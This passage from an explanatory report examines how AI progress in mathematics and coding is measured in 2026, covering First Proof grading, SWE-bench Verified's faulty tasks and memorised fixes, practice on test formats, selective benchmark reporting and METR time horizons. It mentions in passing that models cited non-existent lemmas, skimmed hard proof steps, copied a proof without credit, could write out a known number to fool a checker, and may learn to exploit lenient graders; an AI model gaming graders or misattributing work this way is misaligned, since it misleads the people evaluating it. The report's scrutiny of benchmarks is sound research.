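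Thirty experts met at Harvard to grade the 39 solutions. The solutions carried animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them. At least two experts read each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, which any competent specialist could make without another review.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade across the four systems, so no single system passed more than seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* says the best system got six or seven problems basically right. Technical faults also affected the results. One scaffold produced nothing for the sixth problem, and timeouts corrupted several of another scaffold's runs.

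The contributors' notes suggest that the time a person needs to solve a problem is a poor guide to whether AI can solve it. Three specialists took four to five weeks to solve a problem about random fluctuations in heat flow, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth solved his geometry problem in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it, but no system made substantial progress on it.

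The referees' reports also contain the best-documented case of overlap with the literature. Richard Schwartz had adapted a problem from his own published proof about paper Möbius bands, changing it so that nobody could simply quote the old result. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Some kept his labels for the points, B, T, D and H, without citing his paper for that part of the argument. Grading for correctness alone would not distinguish these solutions from the new approach to the heat problem.

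Other solutions failed at the crucial step. In a probability problem, two systems based their proofs on a lemma that they attributed to published papers, but the papers didn't contain it, and a version of the lemma is an open conjecture. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones, so someone who only skimmed them could easily take them for correct.

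The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on new problems. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution. Marks ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists which models each system used.

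| System | Main AI model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil, a scaffold that used Astra, produced two more correct solutions than Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 instead of $36, or more than $900 for each additional solution. MerLean, another scaffold that used Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra alone.

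Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. A mathematician who has to check every proof might prefer it to a system that got three right and seven wrong, which is why the organisers changed the marking. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, and all its solutions contained major errors.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round, but chance or the choice of problems may explain part of the improvement. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to over 99%, and seven out of ten with a rate from 35% to 93%. The new problems could have longer solutions, of up to 12 pages, and the marking was different. Within the third round, only three of the five systems ran with web search switched on.

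### Open problems without a Lean proof

Two other benchmarks use open problems but need neither Lean nor human referees. The solution to each problem is an object that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check, such as a graph with certain properties. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is such an object. HorizonMath has 101 of these problems, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50, each with its own checking program.

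Adamczewski and Bloom see several weaknesses in this approach. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit the format. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release are counterexamples, which gives some idea of how much the format leaves out. The checks can also be wrong. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value agrees with a known number to many decimal places, so a model could cheat by writing out the number. The benchmark needs an AI judge to catch this. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their checking programs might not have recognised a correct solution. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system might score only 60%.

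Aigazine reports scores on a benchmark of 100 problems from Oxford researchers, apparently HorizonMath. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 3%. The easiest level consists of problems within human reach, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of those and the other two models 30%. If that level has ten problems, which would fit these figures, GPT-5.4 Pro solved five of them and only two unsolved problems, and the other models solved no unsolved problems. GPT-5.4 Pro's success rate on unsolved problems would then be 2 in 90, or about 2%, which is less than a third of its overall score.

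*OpenProblemBench* has 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and evaluators judge the solutions without an answer key. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 14% averaged over the evaluators, and every other system scored below 8%.

Three of these tests have therefore measured nearly the same model, since FrontierMath Erdős used an early version of it:

| Test | Problems | GPT-6 Astra's score |
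|---|---|---|
| First Proof, third round | 10 solved but unpublished | 70% |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 open | 14% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open, chosen for interest and difficulty | 3% |

The range from 3% to 70% is much wider than the 1% to 9% range of success rates from January to October. The wider range comes mainly from differences in the problems and the standard of proof, so no single number can represent AI's success rate in mathematical research. Astra did better than every other single model on all three tests, and a shared set of problems can support that kind of conclusion.

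### What the controlled tests miss

Controlled tests also have drawbacks. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. If the argument uses a standard theorem that Lean's library lacks, the model first has to prove that theorem, which can be more work than the new argument. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Human referees would accept a citation of the theorem. However, thirty experts have to meet again for every new round of First Proof, while a computer can check any number of Lean proofs.

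The tests also exclude some work that mathematicians value. If a model showed that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous unsolved one, experts might consider the matter closed for now, but the result would earn no credit on FrontierMath Erdős.

Bloom acknowledges that the choice of problems is personal. Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum, because both he and Erdős liked the subject. One new insight could in principle solve all seven and raise a model's score by ten percentage points. First Proof spreads its ten problems over different fields, but it has only one problem per field, and most of its contributors work in the United States.

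Budgets may be the greatest limitation of FrontierMath Erdős, which allows 72 hours per conjecture. If all 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The benchmark's results already show that the limit matters, because both disproofs of #1 and the proofs of #548 and #571 cost more than $300. The score is useful to a mathematician who has $300 to spend on a problem, but the largest projects are more informative about the most that AI can do, even though their failures, costs and human help are the hardest to find out.

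Research also involves more than solving problems. Tao worries that companies will concentrate on results that are easy to quote, such as the number of solved problems, and that mathematics will fill up with correct proofs that nobody understands. His rule is that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. None of the Lean-based scores measures whether people understand a proof, but First Proof marks explanation and credit separately from correctness. In its third round, only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative marks for their writing.

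## Whether rising benchmark scores show rising ability

Unlike most announcements of AI-assisted proofs, benchmark scores count failures, but they can rise without a matching rise in ability. A score may go up because the model has seen the questions or practised that type of task, or because the grader accepts bad work. Companies can also announce only the tests their models do well on. Several of these problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that developers routinely cited when releasing new models.

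### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task is a problem that somebody reported in one of 12 open-source projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The testers then run two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

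Some reports in SWE-bench were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a version that people had checked. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers did the checking, with three reviewing each task. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this version too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

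The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix fails if its function has another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that wasn't in the description. For example, one programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the task's description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three.

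About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could get without inside knowledge.

Some models had information that the task descriptions left out. The projects' code and release notes are public, and many companies train on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score, slightly more than the whole six-month rise, though earlier models may have solved some of them in the same way.

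OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they could recall about every task, in exchanges of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from the task's identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another AI model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

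Leaks and faulty tests are worse together. When a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, a model that has memorized the original fix passes, while a model that works out its own fix fails. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but didn't estimate how many points this added. The audit is a good reason to ignore the last few points of progress, but a weaker reason to dismiss the larger gains before them, which OpenAI still regards as a strong signal.

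The scaffold can also raise a score. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. When Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, scores for the same models rose significantly. It retested key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

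Even a sound set of tests covers only part of what programmers want from a change. A project's maintainers may reject working code because it is hard to read or makes changes nobody asked for. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether maintainers would accept the code.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests check whether the code works, while a rubric the maintainers wrote also covers style and the project's conventions. Version 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, still grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November.

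OpenAI had recommended another replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder leaks. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, reports that it has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad changes that the grader accepts) than SWE-bench Pro, but admits that grading with rubrics is subjective. FrontierCode 1.1 also used real problems from open-source projects, so later models may have seen some of the fixes.

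### How common faulty tasks are

SWE-bench Verified had more human checking than most benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for similar faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reads each task's instructions, software environment and grading rules, and rates any fault as minor or major. A major fault makes the task unsolvable as written. For example, the instructions may require a model to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed.

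The agent found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate varied widely by field:

| Field | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 38.4% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 13.2% |

Mathematics does well because most answers are numbers that a simple program can check. Medicine and professional work, where people most want to know whether they can rely on AI, do much worse.

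The agent also makes mistakes. Human reviewers checked 56 of its major findings and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, it fully identified 14 of the 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had found independently. Because the agent reports some faults that aren't real and misses others that are, the true share of faulty tasks could be above or below a quarter.

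These faults mostly make models look worse than they are. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. In these audits the agent could read records of the models' attempts, so the researchers tested whether it was reporting faults simply because models had failed. They concluded that this did not explain the extra faults it reported.

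Faulty tasks can still make scores rise misleadingly. If maintainers repair them between two models' tests, the second model scores higher even with the same ability. If a grader accepts wrong answers, models may learn to exploit that flaw. Removing the faulty tasks also changed some models' rankings, so faults don't affect every model equally.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) proposes auditing and repairing benchmarks regularly after their release, as programmers do with software. It warns that tasks which rely on live online services can become easier or harder after an audit. To compare an old model with a new one, testers would then have to run both on the same version of the benchmark.

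Companies may keep citing a benchmark after researchers publish its faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 model announcements came after FutureHouse's report.

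### Practising for the type of task

A company can raise its model's scores without using leaked questions, for example by training the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, but they asked how much of the apparent progress it explains.

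They tested 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began around then to mention practices that amount to training for the test. Newer models had often used more computing power too, so the researchers separated the two effects with this equation:

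$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold $c_e$, models do no better than guessing, and above it, $\alpha$ is the gain from more computing power. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. $\varepsilon$ is random error.

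The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, the test of college-level knowledge, and 19.1 on GSM8K, the school math word problems. The researchers then prepared every model with the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which is small enough to be due to chance.

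The older models gained the most from the preparation, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had something like it. To test this explanation, the researchers tried to reproduce the gap by giving the preparation to copies of older models. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups then got further training of the same kind, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

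Another experiment changed only the form of the questions. In multiple-choice form, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In "cloze" form, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester counts as the model's answer whichever of the four it gives the highest probability as a continuation. The table gives the newer models' lead on MMLU, on ARC Challenge (school-level questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

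| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a clear lead only when they could see the answer options. If they had memorised the answers, they should also have led in cloze form, where the options are not shown. They had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

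These results are consistent with continued improvement in AI, because models that used more computing power still scored higher after equal preparation. The equation compares models that used equal computing power, and the improvement for a given amount of computing power shrank about sixfold by the researchers' measure. That measure leaves out the practical gain from smaller models. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, an older model that took similar computing power to train but has nearly nine times as many parameters and so costs far more to run.

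Practice can also be useful in itself. A model that has practised school mathematics is more useful to people who want help with it, but few people need a model that is good at multiple choice. The study covers models of up to 70 billion parameters from before the current generation, so it can't show how much of the progress in 2026 came from practice.

### Why practice threatens rankings too

The fresh ImageNet test sets lowered every model's score but hardly changed the order. Practice can change the order, because companies do different amounts of it. As a simplification, suppose that a model's score is the sum of its ability $a$ and its gain from practice $p$. The gap between two models is then

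$$S_1 - S_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (p_1 - p_2)$$

A harder test that takes ten points from both models leaves the gap between them unchanged. But if one model is better by 3 points and the other has gained 8 points more from practice, the other leads by 5. Koyejo therefore warns that the stable order of models on ImageNet doesn't protect a ranking from such unequal preparation, which he says can make a benchmark misleading even as a compass.

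Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families of models. Qwen 1.5, whose training data included instructions and answers, seemed clearly better than Llama 2. The Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little of that kind, did no better than guessing. After all three families were given the same preparation for the tests, models trained with the same amount of computing power had similar scores.

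The researchers compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and it became normal for everyone. The researchers recommend likewise giving every AI model the relevant training before comparing scores. But outsiders can rarely retrain the leading closed models, among which the competition is closest.

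### Which results companies announce

A company also chooses which benchmarks to mention. Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% were highlighted for only one model. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

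Companies can choose which benchmark scores to announce. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests, and luck decides which does better on each. Each will lead on about ten. If each company announces only its wins, both can present a model that beat its rival on every test shown. The scores are accurate, but readers don't know how many tests each company ran, just as they don't know how many conjectures an AI failed to prove when a company announces a successful proof.

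The 63.2% doesn't prove that companies hid bad results. It counts benchmarks rather than mentions, so it includes many obscure tests. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents, which may contain other scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a developer may drop a test for strategic reasons, but also because it is saturated or expensive. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for example, have no published scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests with the strongest results for Indian models. Whatever the developers' reasons, readers can't compare these two models with Indian ones on those tests.

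*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" for the company's Llama 4 models and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had achieved all the scores, so customers couldn't have obtained one that did.

Companies also choose which ability they say a benchmark measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning" or another heading. OpenAI also highlighted ten benchmarks of its own. Such tests can be good, as GDPval's paid-work tasks show, but the company controls both what they cover and whether the public sees the results.

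### Tests that are harder to prepare for

If scores had risen only through leaks, practice and selective reporting, the gains should disappear on tests that companies can't see, choose or train for. Several groups have built tests that meet some of these conditions.

Independent evaluators publish bad results as well as good ones, and they can also limit cheating. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it normally gives models the same simple scaffold. It cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, where a model could otherwise look up the human fix. But it can't remove what a model has memorised, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

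Hidden questions make memorising harder. OpenAI notes that experts wrote GDPval's tasks privately, which reduces the risk of leaks. But a company being tested may still have access to questions that are hidden from the public. *The Benchmark Trap* criticises a deal between OpenAI and Epoch AI over FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI used to promote its o3 model in 2024. OpenAI, one of the companies Epoch AI was testing, had funded the benchmark and had access to much of it.

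Another remedy is to write new questions, which can be easy to make. At a team event, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave AI models the manual and asked in which step each part was first used. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that the best models scored about 40%. No company could have trained on those questions, and the result revealed a weakness in working with images that text-based tests would have missed. The article also suggests entering AI work in contests where people already judge each other, such as short-story competitions or awards for research papers. These would provide new tasks and experienced judges, but only a few results at a time.

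A program can produce new questions in larger numbers. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* uses 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, each with a single best move according to the chess program Stockfish. A model can't have memorised the answers, although it may have been trained on a great deal of chess.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* is also meant to rule out such practice. A program plays an undisclosed game at random, stops partway through, and keeps the positions that have one best move. The model reads a description of the position and submits a move, and an illegal move counts as wrong. The models' improvement at these puzzles is therefore good evidence that recent progress includes some ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Practice at similar games may have helped, but that would also be a skill carrying over.

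Results are less encouraging on another Epoch AI test, EBR-bench, in which a model plays a long, complicated board game repeatedly so that it can learn from experience. Models play reasonably well from the start but, as of August 2026, had shown little or no improvement with repetition. Their skill at unfamiliar puzzles therefore seems to come from training, and is little evidence that they would get better at an unfamiliar job by doing it.

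To keep people from identifying the mystery game, Epoch AI doesn't publish its instructions to the models, any example positions or the models' answers. Outsiders therefore can't check the puzzles for the kinds of faults that Wang and colleagues found in public benchmarks.

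## Whether either kind of evidence can measure the speed of progress

Hidden puzzles and freshly written questions are good evidence that AI models have become more capable, but not of how fast they improved. Detecting a change in speed also requires a series of measurements on a consistent scale. In 2026 people tried to judge the speed of progress from benchmark scores, the length of the tasks AI can do, the dates of famous proofs and one company's training records. They reached different answers, partly because the scales work differently.

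### Benchmarks near their ceiling

Even if AI improves at a steady rate, scores on a single benchmark rise faster at first and then more slowly. For example, suppose the best model gains 14 index points every year and is scored on the invented benchmark from the explanation of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1.

| Year | Best model's capability | Expected score | Gain in percentage points |
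|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 5.7% | |
| 2 | 136 | 19.8% | 14 |
| 3 | 150 | 50.0% | 30 |
| 4 | 164 | 80.2% | 30 |
| 5 | 178 | 94.3% | 14 |
| 6 | 192 | 98.5% | 4 |

This benchmark could lead a journalist to report wrongly in year 3 that AI progress had doubled in speed, and in year 6 that it had stalled.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how many benchmarks no longer separate the best models. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, kept text-only ones in regular use, and added others to cover more kinds of test, for a total of 60. For each one, they compared the best score $s_1$ with the fifth best, $s_5$:

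$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}} \qquad\qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the gap between the top five is smaller than chance alone could produce, $R$ is small and the saturation index $S$ is close to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the top five models score between 90% and 94% on 1,000 questions. The test has an index of 0.71, which is highly saturated, if it is counted as about 32 questions, but an index of about 0.00002, which is hardly saturated, if all 1,000 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues used the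 real sizes, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same one of five bands. The index can also be high when the top models all have similarly low scores, so some of the 29 benchmarks may still have plenty of room for higher scores.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and conclude that secrecy alone won't keep a benchmark useful. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. The conclusion is still plausible, because hiding the questions prevents memorising but doesn't stop models from really improving. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two), but chance could explain the difference.

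A score near the ceiling is also a poor measure of one model's ability, because the curve that relates capability to score is almost flat there. If a benchmark has $n$ independent questions and slope $\alpha$, and a model's expected score is $\mu$, the standard error of its estimated capability is about

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

With 100 questions and a slope of 0.1, the standard error is 2 index points for a model scoring 50% and 10 points for one scoring 99%. At 14 points a year, those errors equal about seven weeks and nearly nine months of progress, and the larger one could easily hide a change of speed.

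### Points without a natural unit

An aggregate index deals with the ceiling by linking old tests to new ones, but its points still have no natural unit. The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can be rewritten with $K = e^{C/20}$ in place of a model's capability $C$, and $L = e^{D/20}$ in place of a benchmark's difficulty $D$:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}} = \frac{K^{20\alpha}}{K^{20\alpha} + L^{20\alpha}}$$

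Both sides give the same expected score for every model on every benchmark, so no data could favour one scale over the other. But if the best model gains 14 points a year, $C$ rises in a straight line while $K$ doubles every year. Two people with the same results could therefore report different trends, steady progress if they plot $C$ and exponential growth if they plot $K$.

A line that gets gradually steeper is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. A sharp corner is better evidence, because a smooth change of scale can bend a line but can't create or remove a corner. If the slope of $C$ doubles from one month to the next, the slope of $K$ doubles in the same month. The corner could still reflect a change in what the benchmarks cover rather than a real change in AI.

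### Time horizons

METR tried to supply a natural unit by measuring tasks in human working time. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve for each agent, which can be written as

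$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the agent's time horizon, the task length in human time at which it succeeds half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually spends less than two hours on a task that takes a person two hours.

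Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a horizon has doubled. Kwa (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported a doubling about every seven months over six years. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks, kept some of the old estimates for early models, and got the same long-run figure, 196 days. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, the doubling time for models from 2024 onwards is shorter, at about three and a half months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with threefold at the long-run rate.

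In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steadily improving models would pass through the easier range quickly and seem to accelerate. This can't fully explain the faster doubling, because models also improved that fast well above that range. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and more than twice that, 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, released about three and a half months later. But the margin of error for Opus ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so this comparison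 alone is weak evidence.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in these times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length could. In an article for METR (2026), one of the original work's main authors reports such a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. The human times for most of the longer tasks are estimates rather than measurements, and if those estimates are systematically off, METR could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

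Then the time horizons saturated too. A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so measuring it requires tasks that the agent fails, and METR had few long ones. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to write and require paying professionals to spend days on each.

METR's next update, published in November, was Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needed judgement. When METR asked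 models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

AI may therefore have no single speed of progress. METR had already found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with the ones OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If these ratios were constant, they would not affect the speed, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The record covers only four months at one company, but it comes from real work, which METR's tidy tasks only approximate.

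### How Epoch AI tests for acceleration

The best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, the rate was 6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates each rate by fitting a line only to models that set a record when they were released, 13 with reasoning and 10 without.

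Almost any curved line fits past data better than a straight one, so a good fit is poor evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which is how well curves fitted to earlier data predict later results. It fits eight curves to the early data, including a single straight line, a pair of lines for models with and without reasoning, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It measures how far each curve misses later results, chiefly those of the following six months, then adds one more observation and repeats the process. It also tries versions of the data that allow for companies releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is.

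They ran the test on four measures. The index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these three, the pair of lines predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained as much for those conditions, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

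This is the strongest benchmark evidence of acceleration, but it has two limits. First, the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so models can be trained automatically. Second, several smoothly rising curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The sudden break, which would still appear if the scale changed, is therefore less certain than the acceleration on Epoch AI's scale.

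Another argument is about when progress sped up and for whom. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic's own version of the index. METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

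*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of short posts, suggests a simpler cause. OpenAI's models drove the index's acceleration in 2024, when Anthropic's models showed none. The slope of Anthropic's own trend line roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company may therefore have sped up once, when it began large-scale training in reasoning, with Anthropic a year behind. If so, Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 is not evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and there is no reason to expect a third doubling. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit AI coding agents becoming useful in late 2025.

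### Why milestones come early and in bursts

A milestone needs only one success, and an AI can succeed once long before it can do so regularly. The dates of milestones, which people use to judge the speed of progress, may therefore not show when an AI became reliable.

An example with invented constants shows how long before. Suppose that the chance of solving a problem follows the index's logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, and that the problem lies 69 points above a model's level. The model solves it about once in 1,000 tries, since

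$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{6.9}} \approx 0.001$$

If somebody makes 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

At 14 points a year, models would need about five more years to close the 69-point gap and solve the problem half the time. For anyone who needs that success rate, the date of the first success would be about five years too early to count as the date when AI "could do" such problems.

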